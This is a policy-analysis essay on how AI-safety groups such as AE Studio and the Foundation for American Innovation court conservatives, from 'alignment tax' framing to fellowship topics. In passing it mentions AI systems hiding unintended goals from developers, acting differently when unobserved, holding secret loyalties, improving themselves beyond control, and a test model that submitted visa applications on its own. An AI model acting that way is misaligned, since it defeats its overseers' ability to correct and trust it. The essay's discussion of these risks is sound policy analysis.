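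The company published that figure in *Making a conservative case for alignment* in November 2024, after Donald Trump had won the presidential election. By then its staff had met members of the House task force on AI, senior congressional aides and think-tank researchers. The staff began with technical basics, such as how little anyone understands about what happens inside a model and how reliably models improve with more computing power and data. They also described weak security at the big AI companies and China's theft of American technology. They wrote that these talks consistently led to "oh shit, this seems like a big deal" moments.

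Faison tells Republicans that they don't need to agree on climate change. AE Studio did nearly the opposite, wanting lawmakers to "feel the AGI" before it asked for anything. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The company found that once lawmakers had absorbed the idea, they proposed remedies themselves, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute. Its staff also told them that keeping AI from disempowering humanity was conservative in the most basic sense, because it would preserve what earlier generations had built.

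It is hard to tell how much the meetings achieved, because the account doesn't identify the offices, the number of meetings or any bill. Its authors also admitted to being "fairly new to the policy space". Even if the meetings alarmed lawmakers, that may not change how they vote. The 21 House Republicans who defended the clean-energy credits in writing in 2025 still voted to cut them.

AE Studio also had an interest in what it recommended. When lawmakers asked how to solve the problem, its clearest suggestion was a public and private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with money for "neglected approaches" that other funders ignore, which is the kind of work AE Studio does. It disclosed this in a footnote, which said its staff were at first reluctant to lobby for their own line of work but became more direct after others advised it. That was more candid than Harrell's written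 testimony on nuclear power, which left out his seat on the board of an industry group. The staff also wrote that the idea had "resonated surprisingly well with conservatives", but its appeal to them is not evidence that the research would work.

### The alignment tax

The company's argument depends on a claim about what developers give up to make a model safe. Suppose a developer can train a model for $1 billion, and making it safe takes another $100 million of computing and leaves it slightly worse at programming. Researchers call those losses the alignment tax. It can include extra work, extra computing or weaker performance, according to *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to release the unsafe version, but if it is high, a company that makes its model safe may lose to one that doesn't.

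Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them or helping them coordinate. The other is to find methods that reduce it. Climate policy has a similar division between making dirty energy more expensive and making clean energy cheaper. AE Studio prefers to reduce the tax, much as ClearPath prefers to make clean energy cheaper.

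In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), AE Studio went further and suggested that safety work could make a system better, making the tax negative. In its survey of more than a hundred grant-funded researchers, about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment work that might also make AI more powerful, which had long worried some alignment researchers.

The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers developed RLHF partly as an alignment method, but it also turned clumsy text predictors into useful assistants, and every big developer adopted it. AE Studio quotes a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, which found that alignment training made large models more capable. The paper also found that it made small models less capable.

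### Solar panels as a model for safe AI

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model called R1, and a group of companies announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres. Both events made Washington take advanced AI more seriously. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, called the change "bracing".

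AE Studio responded that month with *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*. It argued that some officials associated "safety" with paperwork and lost market share, much as people had once thought of clean power as an expensive luxury. Then research, government support and mass production cut the price of solar panels from about $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and many places now choose solar power because it is cheap. The company cited Georgetown, a conservative Texas city that switched to renewable power in 2015 to save money. (Georgetown later lost millions when market prices fell below what it had agreed to pay.) AE Studio similarly expected companies to choose aligned AI for its performance, and early investment to bring down the initially high cost of alignment methods.

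The company listed ten studies as evidence that safety methods can improve performance:

- Two trained small models to correct or criticise the answers of larger ones. In one of them, human judges often preferred the small model's criticism to that of much bigger models.
- Four made models reason better, mostly by having them check their own steps or by training them on right and wrong steps. One reached top results in mathematics with about 50,000 training examples and an hour of training, where a competing method used about 140 times as much computing.
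- Two dealt with the side effects of RLHF. One balanced goals that pull against each other, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other preserved abilities that a model tends to lose in training.
- One reduced factual errors in models that look up documents, and one steered a model by adjusting its internal signals directly.

AE Studio then made three proposals. The government could reward companies that use the best alignment methods with grants, computing time or preference in contracts, "without penalizing nonadoption". Funders could set large numbers of AI agents to work on alignment research, which the company thought would be worthwhile even if only 1% of the results were useful. The government could also require data centres built on federal land, or with federal money, to use a share of their computing for alignment research that is "capability-friendly".

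ClearPath could have written the first of these. The third is a mandate, though only for companies that want something from the government. The word "capability-friendly" also narrows the mandate, since research into when a developer should stop training a dangerous model would be useful for safety but would hardly qualify.

### The same proposals with a fighter jet

AE Studio also published a version for conservatives, *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*. Most of the text is identical, but the main example is the F-16 fighter plane instead of solar power. According to the essay, a group of officers and analysts known as the Fighter Mafia wanted a light, agile plane when the military preferred heavy ones. Their superiors thought them naive, but the F-16 proved itself in combat, and air forces around the world bought it. Guided weapons replace falling solar prices in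 the argument, and incentives for defence contractors replace solar subsidies. The first essay advised readers to treat right-leaning policymakers as equal partners, and this one asks them to treat "us conservatives" that way.

The three proposals did not change, so this is framing in the narrower sense of giving the same policy a new description. Bernauer and McGrath found almost no effect when they did this with climate policy. AE Studio might do better, since few Republicans had firm views on alignment research in 2025, but nobody seems to have tested the two descriptions against each other.

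The F-16 is a worse comparison than solar power. The Fighter Mafia wanted a light plane because they thought it would win dogfights. They weren't asking pilots to give anything up for other people's safety, so the plane's success isn't evidence against a safety tax. It shows only that an unpopular design can turn out to be better.

The version for conservatives also dropped two footnotes from the first essay. In one, AE Studio had conceded that methods like those in its ten studies were "highly unlikely to be sufficient for aligning superintelligent systems", meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds, and that improving a model's abilities can give it more ways to get around human oversight. In the other, it had allowed that a global pause in AI development might eventually become plausible. The version for conservatives still mentions existential threats, but a Republican aide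 who read only that one would not learn that AE Studio thought the advertised methods would probably fail in the most dangerous case. AE Studio may have wanted a shorter text, but it should have cut these sentences last, because the case for spending public money on unconventional research is that the present methods aren't good enough.

### Where the comparison with clean energy fails

A solar panel directly serves the purpose of climate policy, since every kilowatt-hour it supplies in place of coal avoids some emissions. It is much less clear that the ten studies address the main danger from advanced AI. Alignment researchers worry about a capable system that pursues goals its developers didn't intend and hides this from them. Four of the ten studies are about reasoning correctly, which such a system could do perfectly. The study on lost abilities, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*,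 is evidence that alignment training can weaken a model's abilities, and its method limits that loss without producing a gain.

Alignment researchers share these doubts. In an open letter, AE Studio reported that fewer than one in ten of those it surveyed thought today's methods would solve the core problem before AGI. Some of the company's own research, including a training method meant to make models less deceptive, is more relevant than the studies it cited.

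A commenter on the first essay also objected that it assumed nobody would soon build unaligned superintelligence with current methods. A defender of the essay replied that they hoped there was enough time, and that with uncertain timelines it was better to have alignment advancing than not. The response was that this would be right if timelines were fixed from outside, "but they are not". If alignment research makes models more capable, it also brings dangerous systems closer. The clean-energy comparison obscures this risk, because cheaper solar panels don't make coal smoke worse.

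Buyers can also judge clean electricity more easily than aligned AI. Electricity from a solar farm works the same as electricity from a coal plant, and the price is on the bill. A company choosing between two AI systems can test which one writes better code, but it can't easily test whether either would behave the same way if it had more power or thought nobody was watching. RLHF has a similar problem because it rewards answers that people approve of, which may not be the honest ones. So customers will pay for the part of alignment they notice. Scandals may make them notice more. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, described a public backlash after a series of incidents with rogue AI systems that year. But a scandal comes after the failure, which is too late for the worst cases.

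Solar power didn't become cheap through customer choice alone, either. Germany and other countries built up the industry with feed-in tariffs, which AE Studio suggested imitating. These oblige electricity companies to buy solar power at a generous fixed price for many years, and their customers usually pay for it. ClearPath would call that a mandate. The history is a reasonable argument for subsidising alignment, but a poor one for keeping quiet about the danger, because governments accepted the cost partly out of worry about climate change.

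Another commenter asked whether a government that subsidised alignment research could tell it from ordinary product work that a company had relabelled. The government has struggled to check claims for the carbon capture credit, even though that credit pays by the tonne, and alignment research has no such unit. The problem is worse if AE Studio is right about the negative tax, because the same project would then improve both safety and sales, and every developer could honestly claim the money.

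A negative tax also weakens the case for a subsidy. No government had to pay companies to adopt RLHF, for example. Public money makes most sense for research that companies would not fund themselves. This supports AE Studio's request for government grants for risky projects much better than its proposal to reward companies for using methods that are already profitable.

### Does talk of a race raise the danger?

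AE Studio's case to Republicans in 2024 relied heavily on competition with China. Two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had warned against this kind of language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They thought talk of a race could do harm even if no race was under way, because people who believe they are racing have less reason to cooperate or take care. An actual race would tempt developers to cut corners on safety and could increase the risk of conflict. Winning would also be dangerous, since it would give great power to whoever came first.

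A simple mathematical model supports part of this. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to be the first to build a powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, which makes a disaster more likely if it wins. The danger tends to grow with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. Framing AI as a matter of national strength feeds that hostility, though a model this simple can't show by how much.

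*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues against a crash programme to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, then racing for it would give rivals a reason to strike first, raise the chance of losing control of the system, and threaten democracy in the winning country. The assumption used to justify the race therefore also makes it self-defeating. This argument applies less obviously to AE Studio's Manhattan Project, which was for safety research, but an office that likes the phrase may fund a crash programme to build superintelligence instead.

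AE Studio's reply is that a country gains nothing by being first to build something it can't control. Its staff wrote that an AGI outside anyone's control would threaten American sovereignty as much as one built in China, so America had to lead in both capability and safety. This is a good reply, and it states the danger, but it persuades only people who believe that losing control is a real possibility. An official who doubts this will keep the part about beating China and leave safety for later, if there is time.

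AE Studio's evidence about China also supports more than one policy. The company reported that several China experts believed Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, was sincerely worried about uncontrolled AI, though it advised readers to treat official statements skeptically. It concluded that America should show strength by solving alignment first. But if Xi is worried, that is at least as good a reason to negotiate limits binding both countries.

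### What the federal government adopted

Federal language on AI has shifted from safety towards competition. President Biden's 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI opened with AI's potential for "both promise and peril" and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. His order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, said America was "in a race for global technology dominance", as Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* records.

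In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute, whose budget some of AE Studio's contacts had wanted to raise, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as ending the use of national security to justify censorship and regulation. The centre kept testing models by agreement with their developers, particularly for whether they could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. ClearPath had similarly dropped "climate" from the name of its leadership programme that year. The government had made a more important change in January, when it revoked the duty to report safety tests.

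An argument like AE Studio's did appear in the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sums up the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations", but the plan also recommended research into interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for risky research, was to lead this work. The reasoning, close to AE Studio's, was that the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict, so understanding them would let the country use them more fully. AE Studio had asked for research funding on the DARPA model five months before the plan came out.

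That doesn't mean AE Studio caused it. Dean Ball, a policy writer whose alignment proposals the company had praised in 2024, was working at the White House and drafted much of the plan. He already held these views, so this looks like another case of helping a sympathetic insider, as ClearPath mostly does. The plan also only made recommendations. It supplied no money and placed no requirements on companies, and it recommended that agencies favour states with lighter AI rules when handing out certain funds.

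The next steps were voluntary too. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a June 2026 executive order, credits America's lead partly to the country's refusal to accept "overly burdensome regulation". It set up a framework in which developers offer new models for government evaluation. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. The article described the participating developers as "voluntold".

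On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-set goals. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

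This matters more than the new name at the Commerce Department. Safety advocates used "superintelligence" to mean the system they feared, one that exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. If the word also covers spam filters, a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds absurd to a federal official, and a warning about it sounds like praise. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would keep the word for models at or near the high end. Trump seemed to grasp the older meaning. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said in December. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

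In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). At its first meeting, on 15 October, it started a 120-day clock and commissioned a report on the risks of AI from the president's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The advisers don't seem to have published anything by early December.

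The force is also building a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other failures. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, wrote that the force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders told companies that slow reporting "will not be tolerated". But participants discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, and the accord that AI executives had signed in September is, in Trump's words, only "morally binding". The government is now asking for reports without a law to back the request, after scrapping one legal duty to report.

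Alarm probably did more than the competitiveness argument to put model control on that agenda, since the force came after months of incidents and a public backlash. Its supporters did use the language of leadership. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, wrote that the United States should lead in identifying AI's safety risks. The conservative site RedState, however, described the task as "Rein in AI Without Kneecapping US Advantage" in the headline of Christoph (2026), *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*. That headline assumes a trade-off between control and advantage, though AE Studio had spent two years arguing that there needn't be one.

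### What the argument can offer a rule that costs time

By autumn 2026 the dispute was over how fast AI should advance. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own more capable successors. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also warned that people could hardly keep control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", although Meta was competing to build the most capable models.

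Government funding for AE Studio's second proposal could speed up part of what El-Sayed wants to ban, because agents that can do useful alignment research at scale can probably also do research on making models more powerful.

Suppose Congress considered a milder rule requiring a company to test a much stronger model for three months before using it to help build the next one. An innovation argument could present the delay as quality control, since a model with fewer hidden faults makes a better product, but a company that believed this would wait without a rule. The rule matters only when the company thinks saving three months is worth more than the tests, and then the innovation argument supports the company. ClearPath's case for faster nuclear licensing had the same weakness.

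An appeal to national strength can justify the wait a little better, on the ground that losing control of a powerful model would be a national defeat. But the advocate then has to talk about the danger again and answer the objection that China won't wait. The advocate could reply that America is far enough ahead to wait three months, or that it should seek an agreement under which China waits too. The agreement will be harder to argue for if the advocate has described China as a rival to beat.

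It matters how much safety rules would cost. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that they would hardly affect the race, and guessed that the next round, with outside audits and checks on the location of chips, might cost companies "maybe another 1%". Several readers thought this far too low. One wrote that location checks would force companies to redesign how they sell chips and run data centres. Another noted that a cap on the computing power used in training would cost more every year, as companies bought more chips. A third suggested separating light rules, which a country can sensibly adopt alone, from heavy ones, such as stopping work on the frontier, which make little sense without an international agreement. AE Studio's argument suits the light rules, because they are cheap and some may even pay for themselves.

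The competitive-advantage argument offers almost no support for burdensome safety measures, and AE Studio had explicitly rejected them. Both of its essays call outright pauses one of two "extremes" and agree with Sacks that slowing AI would be like ordering the tides to stop. The company had also predicted in 2024 that a Republican government would not tolerate a significant alignment tax. The administration has mostly borne this out, but Hashim and Irwin reported in October that voters "overwhelmingly want AI regulation", and that Leading the Future, a super PAC set up to discourage it, had raised nothing in the previous quarter. The super PAC had even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

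AE Studio could still return to its first approach of explaining the danger before asking for money. Republican offices that heard that explanation in 2024 had at least one reason to accept a costly rule, while those that only read about the F-16 had been led to think that safety cost nothing.

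## A fellowship in AI policy for conservatives

AE Studio's staff could alarm a Republican aide in an afternoon, but the aide still had many other subjects to cover. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October 2026 that no member of the House seemed to employ an aide who worked only on AI. Moran, the Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, planned to hire one for the Congress that begins in January 2027. In other offices, he said, AI is "one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle."

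The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank on the right, runs a course for these aides and other conservatives in Washington. The course is the closest thing in AI policy to ClearPath's staff programmes. The foundation began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, took its present name in 2023, and is now based near the Capitol. It also works on energy, often on ClearPath's side. In early 2026 its president, Zach Graves, co-wrote an article with Jeremy Harrell of ClearPath on federal financing for energy and AI, according to the foundation's *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026).

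### Eight weeks around a full-time job

Fellows keep their jobs and attend one 90-minute session a week for eight weeks, over lunch or dinner, at the foundation's office on Capitol Hill. They read for 30 to 60 minutes before each session and write a short policy memo with a mentor's help. They also attend a weekend retreat, which the next group will have in February. The foundation covers the meals and the retreat and offers each fellow $1,500, though government employees may need their ethics office's permission to take it.

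That comes to roughly 20 hours plus a weekend, while ClearPath's congressional fellows work in an office for a year. So the course can teach the main arguments and introduce people to each other, but it can't give an office an extra staff member.

The Foundation for American Innovation's Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship is open to congressional staff, executive branch officials, think-tank researchers, technology workers who want to move into policy, and a few exceptional beginners. Applicants need no technical background. The foundation wants conservatives who can recognise trade-offs and take competing views seriously, but unlike ClearPath, it doesn't ask them to commit to a mission.

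The speakers it advertises are Samuel Hammond, who directs its AI work; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the military; Alexei Bulazel, senior director for cyber at the White House's National Security Council; and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster technological progress.

Three groups of 20 had taken the course by the end of July 2026. The first course, in summer 2025, lasted only six weeks. A fourth group starts early in 2027. The foundation called the course the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship until autumn 2026, and changed the name soon after Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence".

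In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond explained why the foundation was using the new term across its AI work. "Artificial intelligence" covers everything from chess programs to spam filters, he wrote, and he wanted a separate term for persistent agents that pursue goals and outdo human experts in several ways. He advised the administration to make the same distinction. ClearPath gave less explanation for dropping "climate" from its own programme. The fellowship also dropped the word "Conservative" from its title, though the course is still for conservatives.

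### Where the fellows work

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* lists 38 fellows from the first two groups and their employers. Fifteen work in Congress. Nine are in the offices of individual members, including Senators Josh Hawley, Eric Schmitt, Todd Young and Cynthia Lummis, and three are on the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles many AI bills. Six work for federal agencies or the White House. Eleven are at think tanks and advocacy groups, including the Heritage Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute. One works at Palantir.

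This is a strong list for such a short course. AE Studio's survey found hardly any conservatives working on AI risk, and the foundation has now taught about 60 people. But the list mostly reflects whom the foundation picked. Fellows keep their jobs, so most probably worked for these employers before they applied.

The foundation told supporters in its *Quarterly Update Q3 2025* (2025) that two fellows from the first group had taken AI roles at the White House, but didn't name them. The alumni list has only 18 of the 20 people in that group, none of them at the White House, so the missing two may be the ones who went there. Emerson Alden, listed as a research intern at the foundation, had become a research fellow there by the summer of 2026 and was writing about industrial robots.

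### Money from safety donors and AI companies

Donors worried about AI risk helped fund the foundation's AI work before the fellowship existed. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy, then the largest donor to AI safety, gave the foundation $552,500 for policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety" (Open Philanthropy, *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy*). It later made a final grant of $423,500 for the same work (Open Philanthropy, *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant*). Neither document mentions a fellowship.

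The foundation's other donors disagree a good deal. The foundation thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports work on AI risk, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) on its *About* page. It also thanks DonorsTrust, the Bradley and Sarah Scaife foundations, and Stand Together Trust, which have long funded conservative or libertarian causes. Its corporate supporters and event sponsors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and the venture-capital firm a16z. The foundation doesn't publish the amounts or say who pays for the fellowship.

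Companies that Congress may regulate have given money to a group that teaches some of the aides who would write the rules. ClearPath, by contrast, told Congress that it took no money from industry. As a safeguard, the foundation lets its staff disagree in public and generally takes no position as an institution. This makes it harder for a donor to buy a conclusion, but also harder for anyone else to know what conclusions the fellows hear.

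### Six topics, none of them loss of control

The main fear in AI safety is loss of control, which means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system that is pursuing something its developers didn't intend. The fellowship has six advertised topics, and they have hardly changed since the summer 2026 course:

- an overview of the technology
- national security and defence
- energy for AI, with reindustrialisation
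- competition with China, including chips and export controls
- jobs and the labour market
- "Safety & Family", which is about the effects on children and the family

None of these is about loss of control, and the one session with "safety" in its title is about protecting children. The foundation advertised the summer 2026 course with similar questions about how America could keep its lead over China and what to do about privacy, copyright and lost jobs.

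The fellows may still hear about loss of control in the overview or the national security session. The foundation doesn't seem to have published a reading list, and no fellow seems to have described the sessions publicly, so the best evidence is what the people who run the course say elsewhere.

Hammond knows the arguments. According to the foundation's *Quarterly Update Q1 2025* (2025), he shared a conference panel in 2025 called "How To Make AGI Not Kill Everyone" with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for predicting that superintelligence would kill everyone. In his November 2026 article, Hammond wrote that AI systems may soon automate their own research, which he called "an urgent question of national readiness". He also warned the government against running untested agents on its systems, because they might have "secret loyalties". A course with Hammond as a speaker would very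 likely mention AI improving itself.

However, secret loyalty to somebody is a different problem from loss of control, where the worry is that an agent may end up working for nobody. "Readiness" also suggests preparing for self-improving AI, without addressing whether anyone should hold it back. Hammond's colleagues take a similar line. Drayson's *Updates from the AI Team* describes one researcher who starts from self-improving AI and works out how it would affect nuclear deterrence, and another who argued against a pause in a public debate in Chicago.

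The foundation offers different subjects to people who already care about safety. MATS, a programme that pairs trainee AI safety researchers with mentors, has a group that works with Hammond. The projects suggested in MATS's *FAI AI Team* include a system of outside auditors for AI companies, new forms of corporate governance to keep AI from concentrating power in a few hands, and "Conservative / center-right AI talent development and rapid placement". Loss of control is missing from this list too, but outside audits are one of the main ways anyone would notice it coming.

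The foundation advertises audits to safety researchers, and energy and chips to Republican aides, though a fellow in Washington might well learn about audits under another heading. This goes further than rewording, because the subjects themselves differ. It is like ClearPath's choice of which technologies to show its party.

The foundation's staff do support some mandates to prevent catastrophes. Its *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) describes an open letter that Graves and two colleagues organised in spring 2026. The letter, signed by the heads of major AI companies, asked Congress to require checks on orders for synthetic DNA, because AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The duty would fall on DNA suppliers, not on AI developers. One of the two colleagues, Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, wanted voluntary safety tests for AI models and opposed compulsory licences.

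Adding loss of control to the course would be easy because the reading can be short. AISST, a Harvard student group that works on AI safety, covers it in the second week of its policy syllabus with three pages of an international scientific report.

### Horizon and the America First initiative

If a Republican office wants more help than a trained aide can provide, it can apply to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of fellows with technical knowledge while they work in government or at think tanks. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen applicants for their views.

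By autumn 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. It had also placed fellows in the White House, the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and Heritage. The programme has no conservative label, but a free expert evidently appeals to offices in both parties.

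The Examiner saw this as a problem. Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, and in 2023 it received $11.8 million from Good Ventures, a foundation run by Open Philanthropy's donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies that matter to the people paying them. The Examiner's main example was Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped. Plenty of Republicans want to keep chips from China without any prompting, so the example proves little. A person close to Horizon also told the paper that some fellows doubt the case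 for export controls, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Horizon's connections have become a bigger handicap since then. By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for spreading AI "doom" (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). A Republican chief of staff now has some reason to prefer an aide from a conservative course, although the foundation behind that course took money from the same donor. The two groups also work together. In spring 2026 they and the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, started a network of almost 40 people from government, think tanks and industry. The members meet senior people in AI policy at private dinners, and travelled to San Francisco to meet leading AI developers.

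The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded, has spent its money on an agenda. In November 2025 the America First Policy Institute (2025) announced "Winning the AI Race", a three-year initiative worth $10 million, and called it the conservative movement's most significant investment in AI policy. It has four aims:

- faster innovation and more manufacturing jobs
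- human dignity, which covers biased AI, children and workers
- protection from foreign adversaries
- more efficient government

Loss of control isn't among them. The only outside threat the institute names is other countries. Two of the foundation's fellows work at the institute, where one works on China and the other runs the AI campaign.

Soon afterward, in July 2026, the advocacy group Public First Action announced a larger sum, $15 million, for a project to win Republican support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The fellowship's stipends for a full group of 20 total $30,000, a tiny fraction of either sum.

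### Do the fellows change their minds?

The best argument for the foundation's course is that it reaches people whom a safety programme wouldn't. A Republican senator's legislative assistant could apply to the Federation of American Scientists' programme on AI safety policy, which pays fellows $5,000, but probably won't if they think of safety as the other side's cause. The same aide may sign up for a course on chips and China, and then spend a weekend with Hammond. AE Studio's staff wrote in *Making a conservative case for alignment* that, in their experience, Republicans were receptive to warnings about AGI from people they saw as "authentically in-group". The experiment on solar geoengineering also found that people trusted a speaker from their own party much more.

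Some of the subjects the foundation teaches would also help anyone who later wanted stricter rules. An aide who understands export controls knows which chips matter, who makes them and how hard they are to track. A limit on training dangerous models, or a treaty with China to enforce one, would depend on the same facts. An aide might learn them to beat China and use them ten years later to help write stricter rules.

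A sceptic would reply that the course selects people who already put speed first and makes them better at arguing for speed. Its topics treat AI as something to power, build and win with. Suppose an aide arrives believing that the main danger is losing to China. After eight weeks the aide has met Palantir's chief technology officer and a White House official, has a memo to show, and is the office expert. If Congress considers a rule like the three-month wait for testing, the aide's senator will ask them what to do. ClearPath mostly made friendly offices more capable and did little to change their minds, and the foundation may be doing the same for offices that want fewer limits on AI. The course could also crowd out concern about loss of control, because someone who has sat through a session called "Safety & Family" may feel they have covered safety.

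Some fellows may have been worried about AI risk before they arrived. Scott Alexander advertised the first course in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 378*, and many of his readers have followed arguments about AI risk for years. People also move into conservative think tanks from organisations that study these dangers. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* lists Heritage and the Foundation for American Innovation among the places where the research group's alumni have worked. For a conservative who already fears loss of control, the course would supply contacts and a respectable line on a CV. Even without changing that person's mind, it could help get people who understand the severe risks into government.

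The alumni list fits a mixture of all three. It includes an aide to Hawley, one of the sharpest Republican critics of AI companies, and people from Palantir and the America First Policy Institute. Twelve hours of classes and a weekend retreat probably change what fellows know much more than what they fear most. A course with trusted speakers should shift opinions more than the short messages in the climate experiments did, but nobody has measured by how much.

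### What the foundation could measure

The evidence that programmes like this work usually comes from the impressions of the people who run them. In *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*, the founder of a group at George Washington University wrote that several students were now much more likely to work in AI policy than they would have been without the group. This may be true, but it is the founder's own guess. The foundation's two White House appointments are better evidence, though both people may have been heading for such jobs already.

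The foundation could find out more by asking fellows the same questions on the first day, on the last day and a year later. Fellows could rank the dangers of AI, including loss of control, falling behind China, harm to children and too much regulation. They could also say whether they would support a specific rule with drawbacks, such as the three-month wait. A general question about whether AI should be safe would not help, because nearly everyone would say yes.

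If loss of control rises in the rankings and is still there a year later, the course persuades people. If it starts high and stays there, the course attracts people who were already worried. The sceptic is right if it starts low and stays low while the fellows move into more influential jobs.

Rejected applicants should answer the same questions, because views on AI are changing quickly and the fellows might have changed theirs without the fellowship. The two groups are just large enough to compare. If 40% of 60 fellows and 20% of 60 rejected applicants named loss of control among their three greatest worries, chance would produce a gap that big only about one time in 60. The comparison would be fairer if the foundation filled the last few places in each cohort by lottery from applicants it rated equally, although it would need many cohorts to learn much from so few people.

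Dated job records would also help. The current list doesn't show which jobs came after the course, or whether anyone now works on testing, audits or other protections against severe risks. It is hard to tell this from an aide's job title, so the foundation would have to ask which bills and memos the person had worked on.

It could also test whether conservatives would stay away from a course on AI risk by titling one session "Loss of control" and seeing whether applications fall. The name "Super Intelligence" is already a rough trial of this, since many people still associate the word with catastrophe, but a change in applications for 2027 could equally come from a year of alarming news about AI.

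The quickest evidence is probably in the foundation's files. Every fellow has to produce a two-page policy memo or a similar project on an AI subject of their choice, so there should be about 60 by now. A list of the titles, without the memos or their writers' names, would be enough to count how many of these conservatives chose to write about keeping AI under control.

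## Conservatives who argue from family, faith and human control

AE Studio and the Foundation for American Innovation mostly talk to Republicans about what the country could gain from AI. Conservative populists, who distrust large technology companies and put family, faith and workers first, talk more about what Americans could lose. They have no organization like ClearPath, but in July 2025 they helped win a Senate vote on AI by 99 to 1.

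### How the ban on state AI laws fell

The bill that became the 2025 budget law at first included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. According to Woolf's Transformer article *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, opposition grew only after the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a far-right Georgia Republican, said she hadn't known the ban was there and would have voted no if she had.

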